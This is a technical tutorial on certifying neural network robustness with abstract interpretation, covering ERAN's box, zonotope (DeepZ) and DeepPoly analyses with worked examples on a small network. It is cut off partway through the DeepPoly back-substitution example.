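# Certifying Neural Network Robustness with Abstract Interpretation: How ERAN Bounds a Network's Outputs and When the Bounds Fail

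## What is being certified: robustness, perturbation sets and abstract interpretation

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on whole sets of inputs, whereas ordinary testing only samples them. The most common such statement is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, is a program from ETH Zurich that tries to prove such statements. It encloses all the permitted versions of an input in a geometric shape, computes a new shape for each layer of the network in turn, and checks whether the last shape contains only acceptable outputs. If it does, the result is a certificate that covers every input in the set.

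A neural network can be treated as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a score for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is the answer. The network's layers mostly alternate two kinds of step. An affine step computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. An activation step applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Because it has no loops, a network is in effect a simple program, a fixed list of assignments that runs once from top to bottom, so techniques for proving things about programs can be applied to it.

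### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Networks that do well on ordinary test data can still fail when an input changes slightly. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green once a single pixel is turned green. The paper calls this example arguably artificial, but it also mentions modern cars misreading real traffic signs, including one with an altered digit 3. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They are inputs with small modifications, often too small for a person to notice, that change the network's decision. Attacks usually find them by computing how each class score responds to each pixel and then changing the pixels in the direction that favours a wrong class.

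Before anyone can prove that a network resists such changes, they have to say which changes count. The usual choice is the L∞ ball of radius ε around an input x, which contains every x' such that

|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i.

For an image, each pixel may get darker or lighter by at most ε, independently of the others. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the ball around a handwritten 7 with two pictures, one with each pixel at its lowest permitted value and one with each pixel at its highest. The ball contains every image whose pixels all lie between these two extremes. The set of altered inputs that a certificate is meant to cover is called a perturbation set. This ball is one example, and all rotations of an image up to some angle would be another.

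Now write fⱼ(x') for the score that the network f gives to class j on input x', and let k be the correct class of x. The margin against class j is

mⱼ(x') = fₖ(x') − fⱼ(x'),

and the network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

mⱼ(x') > 0 for every x' in the L∞ ball of radius ε around x and every class j other than k.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, this means that nine margins must all stay positive over the entire ball. The claim is "local" because it concerns only one image, so the next image needs its own proof. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, also uses local claims. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical instance as a digit classifier, one input image, one value of ε and a time limit.

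Singh and colleagues call a network robust on a region if it gives every input there the same label, while Kwiatkowska and Zhang also require that label to be correct. The definitions give different results only when the network misclassifies the original image. For example, a network that labels a 7 and every perturbed version of it in the region as a 1 is robust under the first definition but not the second. ERAN avoids the issue by classifying the original image first and analysing robustness only if the label is correct.

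Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest ε at which the decision still holds throughout the ball. If a verifier proves robustness at radius 0.1 and an adversarial example exists at distance 0.3, the maximal safe radius lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Much of the research on verifiers tries to narrow this interval with a manageable amount of computation.

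*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) writes every property, including robustness, as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One example is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying much more slowly than the aircraft, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. This postcondition limits a single output instead of comparing classes, but verifiers handle both kinds with the same methods.

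### Why testing cannot settle the question

An input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property. A failed search doesn't prove the property, because there are far too many inputs to check every one. Images in MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Singh and colleagues point out that even if each pixel could take only its lowest or highest value, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. The real ball also contains every shade in between. A clever attack examines far fewer images and often finds a counterexample when one exists, but it can miss one.

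So a proof has to deal with all the points at once. Albarghouthi begins from a piece of wishful thinking: imagine a version of the network that accepts a set of inputs X and returns the set of all the resulting outputs,

f(X) = { f(x) : x in X }.

Given that set, one could check whether the correct class has the highest score in every member. But exact reasoning about ReLU networks is NP-hard, so the worst cases take infeasibly long as networks grow. Computing a set that is somewhat too large takes much less time.

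### Abstract interpretation: shapes, transformers and the soundness condition

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, the framework for this kind of certification, in 1977 to analyse ordinary software. In *Theoretical Advances and Emerging Applications in Abstract Interpretation*, Gurfinkel, Mastroeni and colleagues describe it as a theory of approximating program semantics, meaning what a program can compute. The full theory uses a fair amount of lattice mathematics, but certifying neural networks requires very little of it.

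An analysis starts with an abstract domain, a family of shapes used to enclose sets of values. In the simplest domain, intervals, two numbers l and u represent all the real numbers from l to u. We write a for the record the computer stores, such as the pair (l, u), and γ(a) for the set it represents. ERAN encloses sets more tightly, using zonotopes and the linear bounds of DeepPoly.

Each operation in the network then needs an abstract transformer, a rule that takes a shape containing the operation's possible inputs and returns a shape containing the corresponding outputs. For the function x + 1 and the interval [l, u], the rule returns [l + 1, u + 1], so two additions cover the infinitely many inputs in the interval.

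Not every plausible rule will do. Take the absolute value function on the interval [−1, 2] and suppose the rule evaluates only the two endpoints. It gets 1 and 2 and returns [1, 2], which misses the output 0 and everything else below 1. (The same shortcut is fine for ReLU, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.) What a transformer f# for an operation f has to satisfy is the soundness condition:

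f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every shape a.

A transformer is sound if every output that the operation can produce from the input shape lies in the output shape. The output shape may also contain points that no input produces, in which case it is an over-approximation. Soundness does not require the output shape to be tight, so a transformer that always returns the entire number line is sound but useless.

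The condition is valuable because it survives composition. Let f be one layer and g the next, with sound transformers f# and g#. Soundness of f# gives

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

Apply g to both sides. A larger set of inputs cannot have a smaller set of outputs, so

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))).

The right-hand side is g applied to a shape, namely f#(a), so soundness of g# applies to it:

g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

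Chaining the inclusions together shows that running the two transformers one after the other is sound for the two layers together. The same argument extends to any number of layers, so nobody has to prove soundness separately for each trained network. Singh and colleagues, for instance, prove soundness for affine steps, ReLU, the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and max pooling (a step that keeps the largest value of a group). Their proofs cover every network built from those parts, whatever its weights and depth.

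Over-approximation also carries over from layer to layer. Later abstract transformers process every point in their input set, including spurious points the network cannot reach, so imprecision from an early layer can grow by the output layer.

The analysis ends by comparing the final shape with the postcondition. If every point in the shape satisfies the postcondition, then every real output does too, and the property is proved. If some point violates it, that point may come from a real input or may be one of the extra points, and we can't determine which from the shape alone. As Albarghouthi notes, after a failed proof we don't know whether the property holds.

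### Sound and complete verifiers

The same terms apply to whole verifiers. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is trivial to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete under this definition.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define completeness a little more strictly. The algorithm must never return "unknown", and it may return "false" only when the property is violated. This implies the definition above, because the algorithm can then return only "true" for a true property. Their definition also requires a complete verifier to refute false properties rather than leave them undecided.

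A single pass of abstract interpretation is sound but incomplete, a deliberate trade-off. The field penalizes wrong answers far more heavily than inconclusive ones. Under the rules of VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150.

### ERAN and its present status

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, on its page for the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, describes a collection of analyses run from one command line. The user supplies a network, a dataset and ε, and picks a domain. DeepZ uses zonotopes. DeepPoly, from the 2019 paper by Singh and colleagues, uses linear bounds, and GPUPoly runs the DeepPoly analysis on graphics processors so that it can handle much larger networks. RefineZono and RefinePoly use optimisation solvers to tighten the bounds from DeepZ and DeepPoly. All of them rely on ELINA, a library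 for numerical abstract domains. AI2, the first network analyser based on abstract interpretation, is now part of ERAN, and the lab asks researchers to use ERAN as a baseline instead of AI2.

For each correctly classified image, ERAN prints one of three verdicts. "Verified safe" means that it proved robustness, "verified unsafe" means that it found a concrete adversarial example inside the ball, and "failed" means that it did neither. The default mode is incomplete because it can return "failed". An optional complete mode passes the bounds to an exact solver and can take far longer. The lab supplies networks for experiments that range from 110 units to about 967,000.

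ERAN is no longer among the leading verification tools. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists it as one of twelve entrants. By then, the rival tool Marabou was already using ERAN's DeepPoly analysis to tighten its own bounds. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place and ERAN absent. The two reports do not show whether ERAN competed in the years between. The newest publication on the project's page is from 2022, and the installation instructions fetch version 9.1 of the Gurobi solver. This suggests little development since about 2022, though it does not date the last change to the code. ERAN is still a good tool to learn from because its papers explain each transformer in detail and prove that it is sound.

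### A network small enough to check by hand

Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. Its weights are whole numbers, rather than values like 0.031 that a trained network would have. Each input, affine step and ReLU has its own variable, making twelve in all. Both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The table lists the rules and shows the calculation for three inputs.

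| Variables | Rule | At (0, 0) | At (1, −1) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | x1 + x2, x1 − x2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| x5, x6 | ReLU of x3, ReLU of x4 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| x7, x8 | x5 + x6, x5 − x6 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, 2 |
| x9, x10 | ReLU of x7, ReLU of x8 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| x11, x12 | x9 + x10 + 1, x10 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 2 |

We can read this as a two-pixel image and a choice between two classes, whose scores are x11 and x12. The input square is then the L∞ ball of radius 1 around the image (0, 0), which the network assigns to the class with score x11.

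With a network this small it is possible to find the exact range of x11, and so to have something to hold a verifier's bounds against. Since x5 and x6 are both ReLU outputs, neither is negative, so x7 is never negative and x9 equals x7. Substituting the rules into one another gives

x11 = 1 + x5 + x6 + max(0, x5 − x6) = 1 + max(x5 + x6, 2·x5).

The smallest possible value of x11 is 1, attained at (0, 0). Its largest value depends on the two terms inside the maximum. The first, x5 + x6, is at most 2. If x3 and x4 are both positive, the sum equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. Otherwise, at most one of x5 and x6 is nonzero, and it is at most 2. The second term, 2·x5, reaches its largest value of 4 only at (1, 1), where x1 + x2 = 2, so x11 is at most 5. Because the network is continuous, x11 also takes every value in between, and its true range is exactly [1, 5].

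Three properties of this network, each over the whole input square, will serve as test cases:

- **A:** x11 > x12. This is true, and it is the local robustness property for the two-pixel image. The margin x11 − x12 equals x9 + 1, which is never below 1.
- **B:** x11 ≤ 5.2. This is true as well, with only 0.2 to spare.
- **C:** x11 ≤ 4.5. This is false, and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

Property C also shows how testing can mislead even in two dimensions. The inputs that violate it are those with x1 + x2 > 1.75, a triangle in one corner that covers 1/128 of the square. A test of 100 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss this triangle about 46 percent of the time.

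A sound verifier can never prove C, and a complete one must prove both A and B. B is more sensitive to loose bounds, because an upper bound on x11 that exceeds the true maximum by more than 0.2 is still correct but doesn't prove B.

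## Propagating boxes and zonotopes through a network

When the abstract domain is intervals, the variables' ranges together form a box, and the analysis computes a new box for each layer. For the twelve-variable example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows where boxes lose precision and what zonotopes add.

### Interval arithmetic

Take an affine step y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ in which each xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. To make y as small as possible, use the low end of xᵢ where its weight is positive and the high end where its weight is negative. To make y as large as possible, do the reverse. This gives

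b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) ≤ y ≤ b + Σ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

For ReLU the two endpoints are enough, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Both rules are sound and need very little computation. They take about two operations for each one in the network, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), which describes a verifier from the French research organisation CEA.

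On the example, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], the rules give:

- x3 and x4 in [−2, 2], so x5 and x6 in [0, 2]
- x7 = x5 + x6 in [0, 4], and x8 = x5 − x6 in [−2, 2]
- x9 in [0, 4], and x10 in [0, 2]
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 in [1, 7], and x12 = x10 in [0, 2]

The true range of x11 is [1, 5], so the lower bound is exact and the upper bound is too high by 2. All the excess comes from x7. The variable x5 reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and x6 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. No input does both, and x7 never exceeds 2. But the box has separate ranges for x5 and x6, so it contains the impossible pair (2, 2), and sound addition must include their sum, 4, in the range of x7.

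Property A, the robustness property, requires x11 > x12. The box allows x11 to be as low as 1 and x12 as high as 2, so it bounds the difference x11 − x12 only to [−1, 7]. The proof fails although the property is true, because x10 is a term in both outputs and the box does not track this. The lower bound of −1 combines a value of x11 computed with x10 = 0 and a value of x12 computed with x10 = 2, and no single input produces both. Lemesle and colleagues give a minimal example of the same effect, in which x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2]. Albarghouthi calls the interval domain non-relational because it bounds each variable separately and does not record how the variables depend on one another.

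For property A there is an easy repair. The last layer and the subtraction are both affine, so we can merge them before doing any interval arithmetic:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

Since x9 lies in [0, 4], the difference lies in [1, 5] and A is proved. The lower bound of 1 is exact. If a classifier's last layer computes the score of class k with weights wₖ and constant bₖ, the margin of class k over class j has weights wₖ − wⱼ and constant bₖ − bⱼ. So a verifier only has to replace the last layer with one that computes these margins.

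The repair works only one layer back. It cannot restore the relation between x5 and x6 because there are ReLUs in between, so the upper bound on x11 stays at 7. This is too loose to prove property B, which requires x11 ≤ 5.2. In a deep network, similar losses occur at every layer, so plain boxes rarely prove much unless the network was trained to keep its interval bounds tight.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of some of these relations. It writes every variable as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols:

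xᵢ = cᵢ + gᵢ₁e₁ + gᵢ₂e₂ + … + gᵢₚeₚ, with every eⱼ in [−1, 1].

Papers usually write the noise symbols as ε, but this report uses e to avoid confusion with the radius of the perturbation set. Choosing 1 or −1 for each symbol to minimize or maximize variable i gives its bounds, cᵢ − Σ|gᵢⱼ| and cᵢ + Σ|gᵢⱼ|.

Importantly, different variables can contain the same symbol. The pair (e₁, e₂) fills a square, as a box would, but the pair (e₁, e₁) covers only the square's diagonal, where the difference between the two variables is exactly 0. More symbols give the shape more pairs of parallel sides. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube. The cube contains all combinations of the noise symbols, and the formula above projects it into the space of the variables.

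An L∞ ball is already a zonotope. A pixel with original value a can take the values a + ε·e, where each pixel has its own noise symbol e.

Zonotopes are more precise than boxes but less flexible than general polyhedra, which can have any flat faces. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains 9 points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope contains 7, and their polyhedron contains 5. Polyhedra would be the best choice if the analysis were fast enough, but *AI2* reports that it took several days even on the smallest networks tested.

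Zonotopes suit neural networks because affine layers cost them no precision. Write the zonotope as c + Ge, where c is the vector of centres, G the matrix of coefficients and e the vector of noise symbols. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns it into

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e,

which is again a zonotope, with the same symbols over the same ranges. Every choice of e gives one point of the old shape, and the same e gives that point's image in the new one. So the new zonotope contains the images of the old points and nothing else.

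In the example, x1 = e₁ and x2 = e₂, so x3 = e₁ + e₂ and x4 = e₁ − e₂. The possible pairs (x3, x4) form a diamond with area 8, which the zonotope represents exactly. The box around the diamond has area 16, so half of the box is unreachable.

### Enclosing an unstable ReLU

All the imprecision of a zonotope analysis therefore comes from the activation functions. For these functions, DeepZ, ERAN's zonotope analysis, uses a rule from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018).

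Suppose the analysis has found that a ReLU's input x lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the output equals x, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. A zonotope can represent both cases exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. The ReLU's graph then bends at 0, so no zonotope matches it, and the rule must enclose it in a larger one.

DeepZ uses a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u. Its other two sides are parallel lines with some slope λ between 0 and 1. To see how far apart these lines must be, look at the difference ReLU(x) − λx:

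- For negative x it equals −λx, which falls from −λl at the left end to 0 at the kink.
- For positive x it equals (1 − λ)x, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u at the right end.

The smallest difference is 0, so the lower line is y = λx. The upper line must lie above it by the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The area of the parallelogram is this vertical gap times the width u − l.

As λ increases, −λl grows and (1 − λ)u shrinks. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

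−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The gap is then −ul/(u − l). (A slope below 0 or above 1 would only widen it.) The centre line runs halfway up, and a new noise symbol covers the distance to either side. So DeepZ replaces the ReLU with

y = λx + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The term λx keeps all the old noise symbols, scaled by λ, so the analysis still tracks how the output depends on the input. Setting λ = 0 would give the rectangle that interval arithmetic uses, with area u(u − l). The best parallelogram has area −ul. For l = −2 and u = 2, the rectangle has area 8 and the parallelogram has area 4.

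However, the parallelogram isn't contained in the rectangle. At the left end, its lower side drops to λl, which is negative, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Albarghouthi calls the two approximations incomparable because each contains points that the other excludes.

For sigmoid and tanh, Singh and colleagues use a parallelogram through both ends of the curve, with λ equal to the smaller of the slopes at l and u. Both functions are steepest at zero and flatten on either side, so the slope between l and u is never less than λ. The difference between the function and λx therefore never decreases from left to right, so its values at l and u determine the parallelogram's vertical height.

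### The example with zonotopes

Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], so both of the first ReLUs are unstable, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5:

x5 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃
x6 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄

In the next layer, e₂ cancels from the sum and e₁ from the difference:

x7 = x5 + x6 = 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄, which lies in [−1, 3]
x8 = x5 − x6 = e₂ + 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄, which lies in [−2, 2]

The cancellation brings the upper bound on x7 down from 4 to 3. The lower bound gets worse, because the zonotope allows x5 and x6 to be slightly negative. As a result the next ReLU looks unstable, although x7 is never negative in reality. Its bounds of −1 and 3 give λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. For x8 the values are 0.5 and 0.5 again:

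x9 = 1.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375e₃ + 0.375e₄ + 0.375e₅
x10 = 0.5 + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₄ + 0.5e₆

Adding these and the constant 1 produces the output:

x11 = 2.625 + 0.75e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.625e₃ + 0.125e₄ + 0.375e₅ + 0.5e₆

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2.875, so x11 lies in [−0.25, 5.5]. To check property A, we subtract x12 = x10 from x11 symbol by symbol. The terms from x10 cancel and leave x9 + 1, which lies in [0.25, 4]. This margin is always positive, which proves A.

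| Variable | True range | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] |
| x9 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] |
| x10, x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 5] | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] |
| x11 − x12 | [1, 3] | [−1, 7], or [1, 5] after merging | [0.25, 4] |

With zonotopes, we didn't need to merge the subtraction into the last layer by hand, because the shared symbols keep track of how the outputs depend on each other. We do have to subtract the formulas rather than the ranges, since subtracting the range of x12 from that of x11 would give [−2.25, 6.5] and prove nothing. PyRAT handles the subtraction by adding a final layer that computes the differences between outputs, as Lemesle and colleagues describe.

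Property B remains unproven because 5.5 is more than 5.2. The table also shows that the zonotope isn't always better. For the margin in property A, the box with merging gives the exact lower bound of 1, while the zonotope gives only 0.25.

The smallest area also doesn't always give the best final bound. If we use the flat rectangle for x9 alone, so that x9 = 1.5 + 1.5e₅, the margin lies in [1, 4], which is better for property A. But the upper bound on x11 rises to 6, which is worse for property B. DeepZ computes each neuron's slope from that neuron's l and u alone, so the slope doesn't depend on the property. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but rejected this because it required too much computation.

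### From AI2 to DeepZ

Gehr and colleagues built AI2 to work with any abstract domain that supports a few standard operations. To handle a ReLU, the analyser splits the current shape into one part where the neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't. It sets the neuron to 0 in the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Then it encloses both results in a single shape, an operation called a join, and moves on to the next neuron.

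For zonotopes, this procedure takes a lot of computation and loses precision twice. The parts of a split zonotope are usually not zonotopes, so each must be enclosed in a new one, which adds unreachable points, and the join then adds more. AI2 can avoid some of the joins by keeping a limited number of zonotopes separate.

In their experiments, Gehr and colleagues allowed the bright pixels of an image to become brighter, each independently of the others. They tested 10 images from each dataset at six strengths of brightening, giving 60 properties per network. On their largest fully connected network for MNIST digits, with nine layers of 200 neurons, they proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, 43 with zonotopes, and 45 with up to 64 zonotopes at a time. On the corresponding network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes.

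The same experiments included Reluplex, a complete verifier based on a constraint solver. Given an hour for each of the 60 properties on the largest MNIST network, it proved none but found counterexamples to some. Reluplex also did not support convolutional networks, the usual design for images, while AI2 handled ones with up to 53,000 neurons.

DeepZ kept AI2's zonotopes but replaced its treatment of ReLU with the parallelogram rule, which changes only the formula of the neuron in question and requires no cutting or joining. The computation grows linearly with the number of noise symbols.

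A small network from Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, shows how much precision the join can cost. Both of its inputs lie in [0, 1], and its hidden layer computes h₁ = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and h₂ = 3x₂ + 1. The score of the correct class minus that of the other class is

4.2 − 2·ReLU(h₁) − 0.1·ReLU(h₂).

This margin is never below 0.1, so the network is robust on the whole square. Anderson and colleagues show that AI2's method fails to prove this with a single zonotope, because after the join the zonotope contains an output at which both classes score 1.2. The proof succeeds if two zonotopes are kept separate.

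DeepZ's rule solves it with one. Write x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Then h₂ is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU becomes 0.5h₁ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃. Substituting both gives a margin of

2.95 − 0.5e₁ + 1.35e₂ − e₃,

and its minimum is 2.95 − 2.85 = 0.1, the true value.

On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, Singh and colleagues found that AI2 was significantly slower and significantly less precise than DeepZ. They also found that DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier that computes linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times faster.

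### Why the cost grows with unstable neurons

Every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that stays in the analysis until the end. The example starts with two symbols and finishes with six. The analysis of an MNIST image starts with 784, one per pixel, and a large network can add thousands more. Each affine layer multiplies its weights by the entire matrix of coefficients, which has one column per symbol.

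*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) compares how the running times of box and zonotope analyses grow over L steps that each transform p variables. A box analysis takes time proportional to Lp², about the same as running the network. A zonotope analysis takes time proportional to L²p³ because each step can add up to p symbols. After k steps there may be about kp symbols, each requiring p² operations per layer, and summing over all L steps gives L²p³, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, where every neuron is unstable, a zonotope analysis of 10 layers of 1,000 neurons could take 10,000 times as long as a box analysis.

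How close an analysis comes to the worst case depends on the size of the perturbation set. A larger ε widens every interval, and more of the intervals then contain 0. DeepZ's measurements on a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units show the effect:

| ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 seconds |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 seconds |

The success rate could be falling because the bounds get looser as more neurons become unstable, or because a larger ball is more likely to contain a real adversarial example. These numbers can't separate the two causes. For sigmoid and tanh, unlike for ReLU, the running time hardly depends on ε, because practically every neuron needs a new symbol whatever its bounds.

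One remedy is to merge noise symbols when there are too many, which PyRAT can do up to a limit that the user sets. The merged zonotope encloses the original one, so the analysis remains sound, but merging loses some of the relations that make zonotopes useful.

### DeepZ's results in 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on L∞ balls around the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 minutes per run. Their largest network was a convolutional one for MNIST with 88,500 hidden units. At ε = 0.1, which lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the full brightness range, DeepZ proved 97 percent of the robustness properties in an average of 133 seconds. On a network with 71,650 hidden units and a branching structure, it proved 95 percent in 29 seconds. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, where it proved 50 percent on a network with 62,464 hidden units, even at the much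 smaller ε of 0.006.

These were large networks for a verifier in 2018, and DeepZ, unlike Fast-Lin, also rounded its bounds outward to cover floating-point error. But the high percentages were partly due to how the networks were trained. The team had trained all three with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training to make networks easier to certify. A fully connected MNIST network with only 3,010 hidden units, which they had trained against adversarial attacks instead, reached 95 percent at ε = 0.04.

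### Zonotopes in current verifiers

Verification tools still use zonotopes. Ladner and colleagues list PyRAT third in the 2026 verification competition and CORA, a zonotope-based tool from the Technical University of Munich, sixth out of thirteen. Neither ranking measures DeepZ's method by itself, since both tools also split hard problems into smaller ones.

PyRAT always runs a box analysis alongside the zonotope and combines their bounds at each ReLU. This partly fixes the problem of negative outputs. In the example, the box shows that x7 is at least 0 and the zonotope shows that it is at most 3, so the next ReLU is stable and needs no new symbol. But the upper bound on x11 stays at 5.5, so this doesn't prove B. PyRAT can also attach the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to each unstable ReLU, which removes the negative outputs entirely. Finding a variable's range then means solving an optimisation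 problem, however, instead of computing a simple sum.

CORA takes advantage of the fact that inputs and outputs share noise symbols. Koller and colleagues use this to translate a condition on the outputs into one on the inputs. For property B, a violation means x11 > 5.2, or

0.75e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.625e₃ + 0.125e₄ + 0.375e₅ + 0.5e₆ > 2.575.

The last four terms contribute at most 1.625. Since e₁ and e₂ are the inputs x1 and x2, any counterexample must satisfy 0.75x1 + 0.5x2 > 0.95. This holds only in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), which covers 3 percent of the input square. The analysis therefore proves B for the other 97 percent of inputs, even though it failed to prove B for the whole square. CORA discards inputs for which B is proved and repeats the analysis on a smaller set that still contains every possible counterexample. The procedure consists of matrix operations, so a graphics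 processor can work on many of these smaller problems at once.

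## DeepPoly: linear bounds traced back to the input

The sides of a zonotope come in parallel pairs, so DeepZ has to enclose an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, and the lower line allows outputs below zero. DeepPoly, the domain Singh and colleagues published in 2019, lets the two lines have different slopes. To compute numeric bounds from the lines, it traces them back through the network until they depend only on the inputs.

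### Two lines and an interval for each variable

DeepPoly numbers the variables in the order in which the network computes them. For each variable xᵢ it stores:

- a linear lower bound, v + w₁x₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁ ≤ xᵢ
- a linear upper bound of the same form, with its own coefficients
- two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ

A variable's linear bounds can use only earlier variables. The shape is the set of points that satisfy every linear bound. This makes it a polyhedron with exactly two inequalities per variable. General polyhedra have no such limit, and their number of inequalities can grow exponentially during an analysis.

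DeepPoly computes the numbers lᵢ and uᵢ from the linear bounds and stores them so that the ReLU rule can look them up immediately. The interval from lᵢ to uᵢ must contain every value that the linear bounds permit, a condition that Singh and colleagues call the domain invariant.

Affine steps lose nothing. For x7 = x5 + x6, the expression x5 + x6 serves as both the lower and the upper bound.

### The ReLU rule

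Let x be the input of a ReLU, with bounds l and u, and let y be its output. If the neuron is stable, both lines are y = x or both are y = 0, and the result is exact. If l < 0 < u, DeepPoly uses the straight line between the two ends of the graph as its upper bound:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

No lower line would do, since the graph touches this one at both ends. For the lower bound there are two natural candidates, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Each forms a triangle with the upper line, and the areas are

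- u(u − l)/2 with y ≥ 0
- −l(u − l)/2 with y ≥ x

DeepPoly picks the smaller triangle, so it uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 when at least half of the input range is negative (u ≤ −l) and y ≥ x otherwise. In the second case, the triangle extends down to y = l, so the stored lower bound must also be l. Storing 0 would break the invariant, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number.

These triangles never have a larger area than DeepZ's parallelogram, whose area is −ul, and the areas are equal only when u = −l. For l = −1 and u = 3, the parallelogram has area 3 and the triangle has area 2. Even with a smaller area, though, the triangle need not lie inside the parallelogram. For l = −2 and u = 2, both have area 4. At x = −2, the triangle contains only the correct output, 0, while the parallelogram extends down to −1. At x = 2, where the correct output is 2, the parallelogram is tighter, allowing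 values from 1 to 2 while the triangle allows values from 0 to 2.

Keeping both lower bounds would give a triangle with area −ul/2, the smallest convex region containing the graph. Singh and colleagues rejected this because the number of lower bounds can grow exponentially. If x5 has lower bounds 0 and x3, and x6 has lower bounds 0 and x4, then x5 + x6 has four: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. A neuron that adds up 100 such variables with positive weights would have 2¹⁰⁰ lower bounds, and the next layer would combine these again.

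### Back-substitution on the example

To find an upper bound on an expression, we replace each variable that has a positive coefficient with its linear upper bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its linear lower bound. The result is at least as large as the original expression and contains only earlier variables. We repeat this until only input variables remain, then substitute the endpoints of the input ranges to get a number. For a lower bound, we swap the two kinds of replacement.

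In the example network, x3 and x4 both lie in [−2, 2], so both of the first ReLUs are unstable and the two candidate triangles have equal area. DeepPoly breaks ties in favour of 0:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1
0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1

For x7 = x5 + x6, back-substitution gives

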